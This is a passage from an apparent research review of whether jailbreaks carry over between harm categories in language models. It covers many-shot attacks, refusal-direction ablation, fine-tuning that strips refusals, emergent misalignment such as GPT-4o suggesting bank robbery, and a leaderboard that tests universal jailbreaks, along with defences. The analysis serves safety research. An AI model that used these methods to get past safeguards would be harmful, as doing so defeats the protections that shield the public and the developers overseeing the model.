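Under the formula, a tenth example from the same category would lower L in the invented case, because it adds 0.8 but its overlap with the other nine subtracts 0.9. Yet Claude 2.0 kept becoming more compliant in most categories as prompts grew to 205 examples from one category, so the redundancy of each pair must shrink in long prompts. The formula also doesn't give an example more weight when it resembles the final question, so it can't explain why examples from the target's own category helped on HarmBench.

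Other evidence supports the general Bayesian approach. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained models to suppress a behaviour, then brought it back with examples in the prompt. Their Bayesian formula accurately predicted when the behaviour would return.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism, in which each example acts like a small, temporary step of training on harmful answers. On two open-weight models, they found that the internal representation of a fixed harmful question moved steadily towards that of harmless questions as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. The two explanations may be compatible, since both predict that more examples will make the attack stronger, but only the Bayesian formula has an explicit term for overlap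 between topics.

### Which compliant examples carry over

If examples of any kind of compliance were enough to make a model answer harmful questions, an attacker could fill the prompt with helpful answers to harmless ones. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing harmless and harmful examples. They asked four open-weight models 1,404 harmful questions, each twice with different examples.

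With the total number of examples fixed, a larger share of harmful ones generally made Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B more compliant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept refusing regardless of the mix.

The researchers next held the number of harmful examples constant and added harmless ones. This made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with the final harmful question. By their fitted formula, adding 31 harmless examples would roughly halve Gemma's odds of complying. It had no clear effect on OLMo and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply.

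Training seems to determine whether harmless examples in the prompt make a model more willing to answer harmful questions. OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of its training. The harmless examples had this effect on the version trained only on example answers, but the effect disappeared after training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues found that this kind of training also made models hard to jailbreak with suffixes.

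With 32 examples of each kind, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo.

Answering other harmful questions often prepares a model to answer a harmful one, while answering harmless questions usually does little. But Dai and Patel did not sort their harmful examples or final questions by category, so their results don't show whether examples from a mild category, such as insults, carry over to a more serious one.

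### Defences

Anil and colleagues first tried more training. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α, so attackers needed more examples but could still succeed with a long enough prompt. Training directly on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples had the same result.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal. Some of the attacks used substitutes for the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. After this training, adding more examples to the prompt had little or no effect on most of their tests. On one set of harmful questions, the share of appropriate answers to the longest attacks rose from about 55% to 98%. On two sets not used in training, it rose from 71% to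 99% and from about 79% to 96%.

They attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the attacks with substitute markers. But their longest attacks had only 48 examples, because the model in their setup could read at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments). For one set of questions, they estimate that jailbreaks might return at about 256 examples.

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt changes, which need no training, against attacks with 205 examples. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, but placing a warning before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. The paper's main text reports these figures as results for deception, but its appendix describes questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61% is much closer to the four-category average in the earlier results (59%) than to the deception figure (73%).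 The researchers did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful.

Position may explain much of the difference between the two changes. Chen and colleagues added one example of a refusal to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that otherwise succeeded 63.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 58.0% when the refusal came at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end, after the harmful question. This agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that later examples have more influence. The added refusal barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

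Adding safe examples to every prompt can make a model less useful, so Zhang and colleagues used a separate detector to add them only when it was uncertain whether a request was harmful, and to refuse clearly harmful requests. On the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the success rate of text attacks by more than half, from 53.1% to 24.4%, and lowered the average score on ordinary tasks only from 72.1 to 71.5.

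These defences strengthen the shared layer, and a developer could apply them to every harm category at once without knowing which one the attacker is after.

### Results on newer models

Developers have known about many-shot jailbreaking since 2024, and some newer models resist it better. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without their defence. But conversations that escalated gradually towards the same harmful requests succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resistance to long lists of examples evidently doesn't protect a model from every attack that builds up over a conversation.

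Longer prompts are also not always more effective. Ma and colleagues found that attack success on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 examples and fell slightly at 128. They suggest that small models may use very long prompts poorly, or that Meta's safety training targeted attacks of a particular length.

Other results are less reassuring. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes the attack as "highly effective" on Google's Gemini Flash, though it succeeded only 12.5% of the time on a Mistral model. Zhang and colleagues used 12 perturbed text examples and succeeded 46.9% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 50.5% on Gemini 3.5. The studies used different requests, judges and versions of the attack, so their figures can't be compared directly. None tested Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

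They also provide little evidence about categories with dedicated safeguards. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* notes that many-shot prompts contain openly harmful text, which makes them easier for filters to detect. Examples about fraud might not trigger a classifier that screens only for biological weapons, but the final question or the model's answer could still trigger it.

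## The search for a single refusal mechanism inside the model

Suffix and long-prompt attacks built on some kinds of request often work on others. One possible reason is that a model refuses all these kinds of request through the same internal mechanism. If so, whatever suppresses that mechanism for fraud also suppresses it for biological weapons. Researchers can look for such a mechanism in open-weight models because they can read and change the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt.

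### Directions in a model's activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a fixed combination of the numbers, and how far a point lies along it can reflect a property of the text, such as its language or whether it asks for something harmful.

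Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

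Removing a direction means deleting the part of every activation that lies along it. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ · x, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far x extends along r̂.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (5, 4) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Their difference r is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). A request for help with fraud at (5, 5) extends 7 units along r̂, and subtracting 7 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.6, 0.8). A harmless question at (1, 2) extends 2 units, and subtracting 2 × (0.8, 0.6) also leaves (−0.6, 0.8). Later layers now receive the same input for both, so they can't refuse one and answer the other. In a real model, the two points would still differ in thousands of other ways, so the model can still give a relevant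 answer about fraud.

### One direction for many kinds of request

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful instructions. The models refused nearly all of them at first, but refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers once the refusal direction was removed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. The direction can also be removed permanently by editing a model's parameters. This cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters and had little effect on most tests of ability.

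The harmful instructions used to find the direction came from four benchmarks that cover many kinds of harm, so the result suggests that most categories depend on it. But Arditi and colleagues reported only totals across categories, which could hide a category where the models kept refusing. The share of requests still refused was sometimes large. After the permanent edit, three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the requests in HarmBench. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), but with only 22.6% with its default one. Something besides the removed direction presumably supported those refusals.

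Researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of prompts, and compared the prompts the models refused with those they did not.

### Directions learned from one harm category

The strongest test by category comes from the defence mentioned earlier for vision-language models, which read both pictures and text. Adding an image to a harmful request can make such a model answer when it would have refused the text alone. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* compares harmful requests that the model answered with harmful requests that it refused:

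d = (mean activation when jailbroken − mean activation when refused), scaled to a length of 1

Both groups are harmful, so the direction d should reflect the difference between refusing and complying more than the difference between harmful and harmless topics. The defence processes each request with and without its image and measures how far the image moves the activation along d. If that movement is a large enough part of the total change, the defence subtracts it.

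Shifting activations along d did change the model's behaviour. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the defence cut attack success on one dataset from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Pushing activations the other way turned 67.7% to 80.1% of refusals into harmful answers, depending on the strength of the push. Pushes of the same size in random directions did so at most 1.6% of the time.

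The researchers then estimated a separate direction for each of five harm categories, using 50 jailbroken and 50 refused samples from that category, and tested it as a defence in the other four. These are the average attack success rates over those four categories:

| Source of the direction | No defence | Direction from this category | Original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 87.0% | 16.1% | 14.3% |
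| Financial harm | 83.5% | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Privacy violations | 84.9% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Self-harm | 86.2% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| Violence | 83.2% | 11.5% | 11.8% |

The original direction came from the whole dataset, and the directions from single categories all had averages within 1.8 percentage points of its average. The uneven protection noted earlier depended on the category under attack and hardly at all on where the direction came from. Financial harm remained the hardest category to protect with every direction tested on it, including the original.

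Here, transfer between categories helps the defender. A developer with examples of jailbreaks for financial harm could also use them to defend against jailbreaks for violence, without first collecting successful attacks in that more dangerous category.

A shared direction might also give an attacker a single target. The researchers tested an attacker with full access to the model and the defence, who optimised one image patch for 100 requests from all the categories. An ordinary patch succeeded on 79% of the requests without the defence and 12% with it. Patches designed to avoid triggering the defence succeeded on at most 14%. The researchers optimised and tested these patches on the same requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch made for financial harm would have worked on violence.

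All five categories were also weak to begin with, since attacks succeeded at least 76.7% of the time in each. The experiment therefore shows that weak categories on one model have a lot in common, but not whether a heavily guarded category would share the same direction. The defence also corrects only changes caused by images, so it doesn't cover text-only jailbreaks.

### Several directions that control refusal

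A difference of means gives only one direction for each layer and position, so it can't show whether others would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for others in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also required that removing it leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

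Researchers found cone-shaped regions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and any direction within these regions controlled refusal. This alone doesn't show that the directions are separate mechanisms, because later layers can combine directions that start out at right angles. When the researchers removed one of two directions at right angles, the other also became weaker in later layers.

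They therefore looked for directions that stayed equally strong when the others were removed, and found several. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last, but their effects added up. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together produced more jailbreaks than removing the difference-of-means direction.

This is good evidence that a model can have several refusal mechanisms, but not that different harm categories use different ones. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions on the same mixed set of harmful requests, so each mechanism could cover fraud, hate speech and weapons. An attack that overcame all the mechanisms would then still work in every category.

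### How much harm categories have in common

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 types of request. For each type, they calculated a direction from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Some types were harm categories, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others were requests that a model should decline for different reasons, such as incomplete questions or requests for a text-only model to draw.

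The paper measured how alike two directions are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. On Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and the paper concludes that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. But the values were much higher between harm categories. Hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.917, compared with 0.415 for hate speech and incomplete questions. Two directions calculated from different hate speech prompts had a similarity of about 0.99, so the directions for hate speech and crime are close but not identical. Some of this closeness may come from the method, which compared both categories with the same pool of harmless prompts.

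These values allow a rough estimate of how much an attack on one category would weaken refusal in another. Suppose an activation lies entirely along category B's direction, and an attacker removes category A's direction. If the similarity between the two directions is c, the activation keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its original component along B's direction. That fraction is 16% for a similarity of 0.917 and 83% for 0.415. In this simplified case, suppressing refusal of hate speech would remove most of the signal for refusing crime requests but little of the signal for declining incomplete questions.

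Results from removing one direction derived from safety refusals roughly fit this picture. These are the shares of requests that the models still declined afterwards:

| Type of request | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
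| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The researchers chose requests that Gemma had originally refused, so the other two models might have answered some of them anyway. In Gemma, at least, a single direction accounted for nearly all the refusals in four categories of objectionable content.

Directions calculated from one category did much worse. On Gemma, removing the hate speech direction overturned only about one of 227 refusals, and removing the crime direction overturned 14%. Joad and colleagues conclude that individual directions transfer poorly. But the 227 refusals included refusals of hate speech requests, so the hate speech direction also failed in its own category. The result is therefore weak evidence of barriers between categories.

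The choice of prompts seems to have mattered more than the category. On Qwen-7B, a direction calculated from a general collection of harmful requests overturned 12.5% of refusals, while one calculated from a more carefully filtered selection of the same collection overturned 87.1%. The paper's main results attribute the 87.1% to a direction mixed from all 11 groups, but its appendix gives that figure for the filtered selection and an average of only 35.0% for a plain mix. Mixing worked better on the other two models when the researchers used only short questions that the model had plainly refused. Those directions overturned an average of 78.9% of refusals on Gemma and 65.5% on Llama.

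Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active on any one prompt. They listed the 1,000 features most closely associated with refusal in each of the 11 groups, and nearly 900 appeared on every list. Other features were specific to one kind of request, such as anonymous threats or instructions for committing crimes. Refusal most likely has a large common core and smaller parts that vary by category. None of the groups covered only biological weapons, so the size of any component specific to that category is unknown.

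### Recognising harm and refusing it

Even one shared direction could have several causes. A model may refuse because it has detected that a request is harmful, and an attack could interfere with the detection or with the step from detection to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), they took the harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from activations at the tokens that follow it.

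Zhao and colleagues then changed activations along each direction. Changes along the harmfulness direction could make a model classify a harmless instruction as harmful, while changes along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without affecting how the model classified the instruction. They also found that, even without these changes, a model may refuse an instruction it internally classifies as harmless.

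The opposite mismatch, in which a model recognises harm but complies, occurs in jailbreaks. The vision-language study found that jailbroken answers often contained warnings about illegal or unethical conduct. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama still rated harmful requests as policy violations almost as strongly as before, while Qwen's ratings fell more.

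Different jailbreaks seem to interfere at different points. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals while a model read three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another model rewords the request | Strongly reduced | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

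With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly once the model began to answer, but too late to change the response. An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also examined whether jailbreaks lower a model's perception of harm. It found reductions, but a different way of measuring the harmfulness direction gave smaller ones on most models.

These differences probably affect transfer between harm categories. An attack that blocks refusal but leaves recognition intact doesn't obviously depend on the topic, so it should carry over from fraud to weapons fairly well. But rewording that makes a fraud request look innocent may do nothing to disguise a question about a pathogen. Two categories could therefore share one refusal mechanism and still be vulnerable to different attacks, because the model recognises harm in each from different evidence.

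### From an internal edit to a prompt

Editing a model's internals is a much more powerful intervention than prompting it. Removing a direction sets the signal along it to zero for every request, however strong the signal was. A prompt can only change the signal through the model's processing of the text, and the change may be too small for some requests.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 3. A fraud request produces a signal of 5, and a request about biological weapons produces a signal of 9. Removing the refusal direction makes the model answer both. If a prompt instead lowers the signal by 3, the model answers the fraud request, whose signal falls to 2, but still refuses the biological weapons request, whose signal is 6. To get answers to both, an attacker needs a prompt that lowers the signal by at least 6.

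Harm categories can therefore share the same refusal mechanism and still have very different levels of protection. Ball and colleagues found evidence that requests differ in this way. Adversarial suffixes were less likely to work on requests that strongly triggered the model's refusal signal without a suffix.

In this example, every prompt that works on biological weapons also works on fraud, so the transfer ratio is at its maximum. That maximum is close to 1 when nearly every attack works on fraud. A very weak category would therefore be nearly useless for sorting attacks even if the mechanism were completely shared, although an attacker might still learn from it what kinds of prompt lower the signal.

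A prompt alone can change activity along these internal directions. Arditi and colleagues added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B, and the refusal signal fell to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the parts of the model that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This could plausibly happen whatever the request was about, but the experiment covered only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

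Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes both to produce a compliant opening and to suppress one of their independent directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. This shows that prompts can exploit at least one of the additional directions. But neither study measured how well suffixes built on one harm category work on another.

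The internal evidence is also limited to open-weight models, most of them small. The single-direction study included models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the comparison of refusal types used models of 7 to 9 billion, and the five-category experiment used one 7-billion model. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support refusal cones with more dimensions. If that trend continues, removing one direction from a much larger model might leave more of its refusals in place, though those refusals would not necessarily be more specific to each category.

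None of this evidence covers dedicated classifiers, which run outside the model whose refusals these studies suppressed.

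## Training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals through further training instead of finding a prompt that gets past them. Several research teams have trained models to comply with one kind of harmful request and then measured how often the models complied with other kinds.

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model in private. When a developer sells fine-tuning of a closed model, the customer supplies the examples but the developer runs the training and can add safety training of its own. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) study attacks on this kind of service in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*.

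Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning trains it using scores on its own answers, so the attacker has to supply harmful requests but not harmful answers.

### Eight examples from one category

Kabir and Tiganj trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning. Each training set contained only eight examples, all from one of six harm categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, or violence and extremism. They then tested the models on 16 categories and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

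Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 across the categories, and the models were only slightly more harmful in the category they were trained on than in the others. The model trained on privacy was the main exception. For comparison, the original Qwen model scored 1.04 and 1.60 on two general sets of harmful requests.

The retrained models also had very similar activations when processing harmful requests, whichever category they were trained on. Training on deception therefore seems to produce much the same altered model as training on violence.

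Kabir and Tiganj found a side effect that may help explain this. Other versions of the two models, trained on 64 examples from many categories, began to accept requests they could not fulfill. When asked about things that don't exist, Qwen went along with the question 99% of the time, up from 61%, and Llama 97% of the time, up from 16%. The training had apparently taught them to comply with almost anything. If so, the harm category of the examples would hardly matter.

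An answer can score high on harmfulness and still not work. A separate test also checked whether harmful answers were valid. The Qwen version trained on 64 examples gave a valid harmful answer to 56% of requests and the Llama version to 66%, compared with about 20% for each original model. Roughly a quarter of Qwen's compliant answers and almost a fifth of Llama's failed the validity check.

Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat their training runs, so nobody knows how much the results would vary. Both models are also small, and broad categories such as "criminal activities" probably overlap with several others. Even so, just eight examples had a large effect in both model families.

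### What the retrained models still recognise

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models trained on 64 examples to assess harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated whether a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would contain usable harmful guidance. After reinforcement learning, both models gave nearly the same ratings as the original models, but they complied with the requests they had rated as harmful. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings collapsed.

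This remaining recognition can affect behaviour. When the researchers added an instruction to consider safety before answering, harmful compliance after reinforcement learning fell close to the original level. They report that the instruction had much less effect on models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their scores for Llama don't show that difference. A company that hosts a model could add such an instruction to every request, but an attacker running a private copy would leave it out.

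Even after supervised fine-tuning, a model's activations may still contain information about whether a request is harmful. Tian and colleagues trained three small models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests about computer security. They then trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using only a model's activations. It scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because they trained a new classifier for each model, this shows that the information was still available, but not that the model processed it as before.

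### One mild request

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft used even less data in *GRP-Obliteration* (2026). They trained 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single request for a fake news article that could cause panic. The request mentions no violence or crime, and they supplied no example answer. Another model scored each response on how closely it followed the request and how harmful and detailed it was.

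The results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B show how far the effect spread. These are its attack success rates on five sets of harmful requests, with no jailbreak in the prompt:

| Test set | Original model | After training on one request |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% |

Sorry-Bench divides its requests into 44 categories. The original model complied with no requests in 25 of them, but the retrained model complied with at least 60% of requests in every category, including 70% for terrorism and 90% for malware. Each category seems to contain only ten requests, so small differences between them mean little. Russinovich and colleagues published this breakdown for one model and say they saw similar patterns in others.

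StrongREJECT also measures how specific and relevant an answer is, so its lower figure suggests that the model's willingness to answer probably spread more completely than its ability to give useful help.

Training on a larger set of harmful requests worked only slightly better than training on one. The researchers multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its ordinary ability that it kept, then averaged the results over all 15 models. The average was 79% after training on a single request and 81% after training on the larger set. The scoring rule, like the objective used to build adversarial suffixes, did not refer to any harm category, which may be one reason the effect was so general.

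One of their results is in tension with Kabir and Tiganj's. They asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after training on the fake news request. An average near 6 is still fairly high, so the model still recognised harm, but Qwen's and Llama's ratings barely changed after similar training. The two studies used different models and different questions, and either could explain the disagreement.

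The spread to other harm categories was much weaker in image generation. Russinovich and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, only on sexual requests. Harmful outputs in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that a language model has already learned to write most harmful answers, so training only has to remove its refusals, whereas an image generator may never have learned to draw some of the content. By the same reasoning, training a language model to write fake news could lead it to answer questions about pathogens, but wouldn't supply knowledge it lacks.

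### Parameters that harmful answers share

There is evidence that harmful answers have a common source in the model, so the spread may not come entirely from refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for parameters that contribute a lot to harmful answers and little to ordinary tasks. These made up at most 0.001% of the model, and setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks.

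The researchers then identified such parameters from one harm category and tested the model on another, leaving out requests that belonged to both. For example, they removed requests for malware that steals personal data before testing on privacy violations. Parameters identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and nearly all other pairs of categories gave similar results.

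Orgad and colleagues found this separation between harmful and ordinary abilities mainly in safety-trained models. Safety training may therefore not only add refusals but also concentrate what a model needs for harmful answers in a small set of parameters that many harm categories share.

Like damage, repairs can spread from one harm category to others. *EVA* (2026) describes a method that edits a model to resist jailbreaks. Editing Llama-2-7B using one HarmBench category also made the model more resistant to adversarial suffixes in other categories.

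### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model responds to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and also produced it by training on bad advice in other fields. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

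A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model offers harmful content that the user didn't ask for. Wang and colleagues showed that a model can lack refusals without being emergently misaligned by testing a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training. It scored only 7% on their measure of misalignment, and its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas. Although this version had no trained refusals to lose, training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

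*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the two failures "related but distinct". Orgad and colleagues found evidence for this by removing parameters from the model. Removing those behind harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, but removing a different small set reduced it.

Compliance with harmful requests and broader misalignment can still occur together. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models that developers and researchers have trained to comply with every request, for example to test dangerous abilities. One of them, based on Qwen3-32B, often gave seriously misaligned answers to ordinary questions, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4 did so far less often. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests, so training for compliance doesn't always remove all refusals. When the researchers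 trained their own models of this kind, adding examples that described a consistent character made the models less misaligned, and they still complied with harmful requests.

Emergent misalignment is also less uniform than the loss of refusals in the experiments above. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

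Emergent misalignment can also be easy to suppress or reverse. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to eliminate it in a model trained on insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that narrow training can have wide effects, but it is weak evidence about whether a jailbreak that works for fraud will also work for biological weapons.

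### What retraining can and cannot show about prompts

The experiments on single categories suggest that one general tendency to refuse covers all the categories, as the work on refusal directions also indicated. If each category had its own independent refusals, training on eight examples about deception should have left most of the others intact, but it weakened refusals across many of them.

But training, like removing a refusal direction, can weaken that tendency far more than a prompt can. Training a model to write fake news might therefore remove its refusals in every category, even though no prompt that worked for fake news before the training also got it to discuss weapons.

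An attacker who can retrain a model also doesn't need to start from a weak category, because harmful requests from the target category, or from many categories at once, would work just as well. Tian and colleagues compared three training sets of 300 examples on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised for programming. Two contained harmful programming requests and the third contained general harmful requests. The general set weakened the model's safety the most, and the resulting model complied with 92% to 98% of requests on three tests of malicious code. The general set may have included some requests about computer crime, so this isn't a clean test of transfer from other categories. The result still suggests that an attacker gains little by matching the training data to the target category.

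Weak categories could matter more on a commercial fine-tuning service. Suppose the developer screens customers' data carefully for biological weapons but less carefully for fake news or hate speech. An attacker could submit examples from the less carefully screened categories and get back a model that refuses less in every category, including biological weapons. The experiments make this plausible, but none tested it against a real service's screening. Fine-tuning would also not remove any separate classifier the developer ran to detect biological weapons content.

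Stricter screening for every category would make this attack harder, though probably not impossible. Domingues and colleagues note that earlier researchers had weakened refusals by training models on small amounts of harmless data, which screening for harmful content would presumably miss.

### Defences during and after training

A developer that sells fine-tuning controls the training process, so it can protect refusals without identifying the harmful examples. Tian and colleagues' method adds eight harmful requests, supplied by the developer, to every training step. It penalises the model if the start of its response to these requests differs from the original model's, and trains it to produce a complete refusal.

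The second part addresses a failure seen in a model trained on harmful programming examples. For 32 requests, that model was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal, but it went on to give harmful content for 22 of them.

In tests on five models, each trained on 300 harmful examples, the defence cut average compliance with requests for malicious code from 95% to 23%. The best of five earlier defences left the rate about 24 percentage points higher than that. The protected models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, and they wrote working code more often than the unprotected ones. A 23% compliance rate is still high for a dangerous category, and these results cover only malicious code.

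Microsoft (2026), summarizing work by Russinovich and colleagues, advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety as well as its abilities. Because the effects spread so far, those tests would need to include harm categories unrelated to the training data. Such tests would help a company that had weakened its model by accident, and a developer could use them to decide whether to release a customer's version.

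Neither measure constrains someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, since that person controls the training and can skip the tests. The developer would have to build the protection into the parameters before publishing them. Orgad and colleagues removed parameters involved in harmful answers, which is a possible starting point, but fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored those answers. Some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to understand models and say it is not yet a defence developers could deploy.

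## The same attacks tested in five dangerous domains

Most of the experiments so far used small open-weight models without dedicated safeguards, and few of them tried one attack in several harm categories. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to what a real attacker would face. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of 1,500 attacks on leading commercial models and scored each attack separately in five harm categories, which they call domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

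All five domains involve severe harms, so the study provides no direct evidence about fraud or hate speech. But protection varied widely among the five. Two of the models were weak in four domains and strong in one, which is the situation where cross-category transfer would matter.

### The attacks and the requests

Jailbreaks often combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities, and adapted them to work with any harmful request. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they tested two samples. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced specialist assembled another 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice but not tuning them to any model or domain.

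The attacks did not change in response to a model's refusals, so the test measures how well ready-made attacks carry over between domains. It does not measure what an attacker might learn by practising in one domain.

There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half asked for specific technical information that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. Outside experts reviewed the technical half. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge often has ordinary industrial uses, so some requests in those domains may be milder than the rest.

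Automated judges scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful for a request only if the answer passed all three. The judges did not check whether the information was accurate.

### The funnel

Running every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts for four models. Timm and colleagues instead used a funnel, which tests all the attacks on a few requests and only the promising ones on more:

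| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts for four models and should screen out few good attacks. If successes on different requests are independent, an attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests has a 97% chance of passing, compared with about 6% for one that works on 20%.

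An attack passed or failed in each domain separately, so it could fail the first stage in biology and still reach the last stage in explosives. Timm and colleagues call an attack a "universal jailbreak" for a domain if it passes the last stage, which means it works on at least three-quarters of the requests in that domain.

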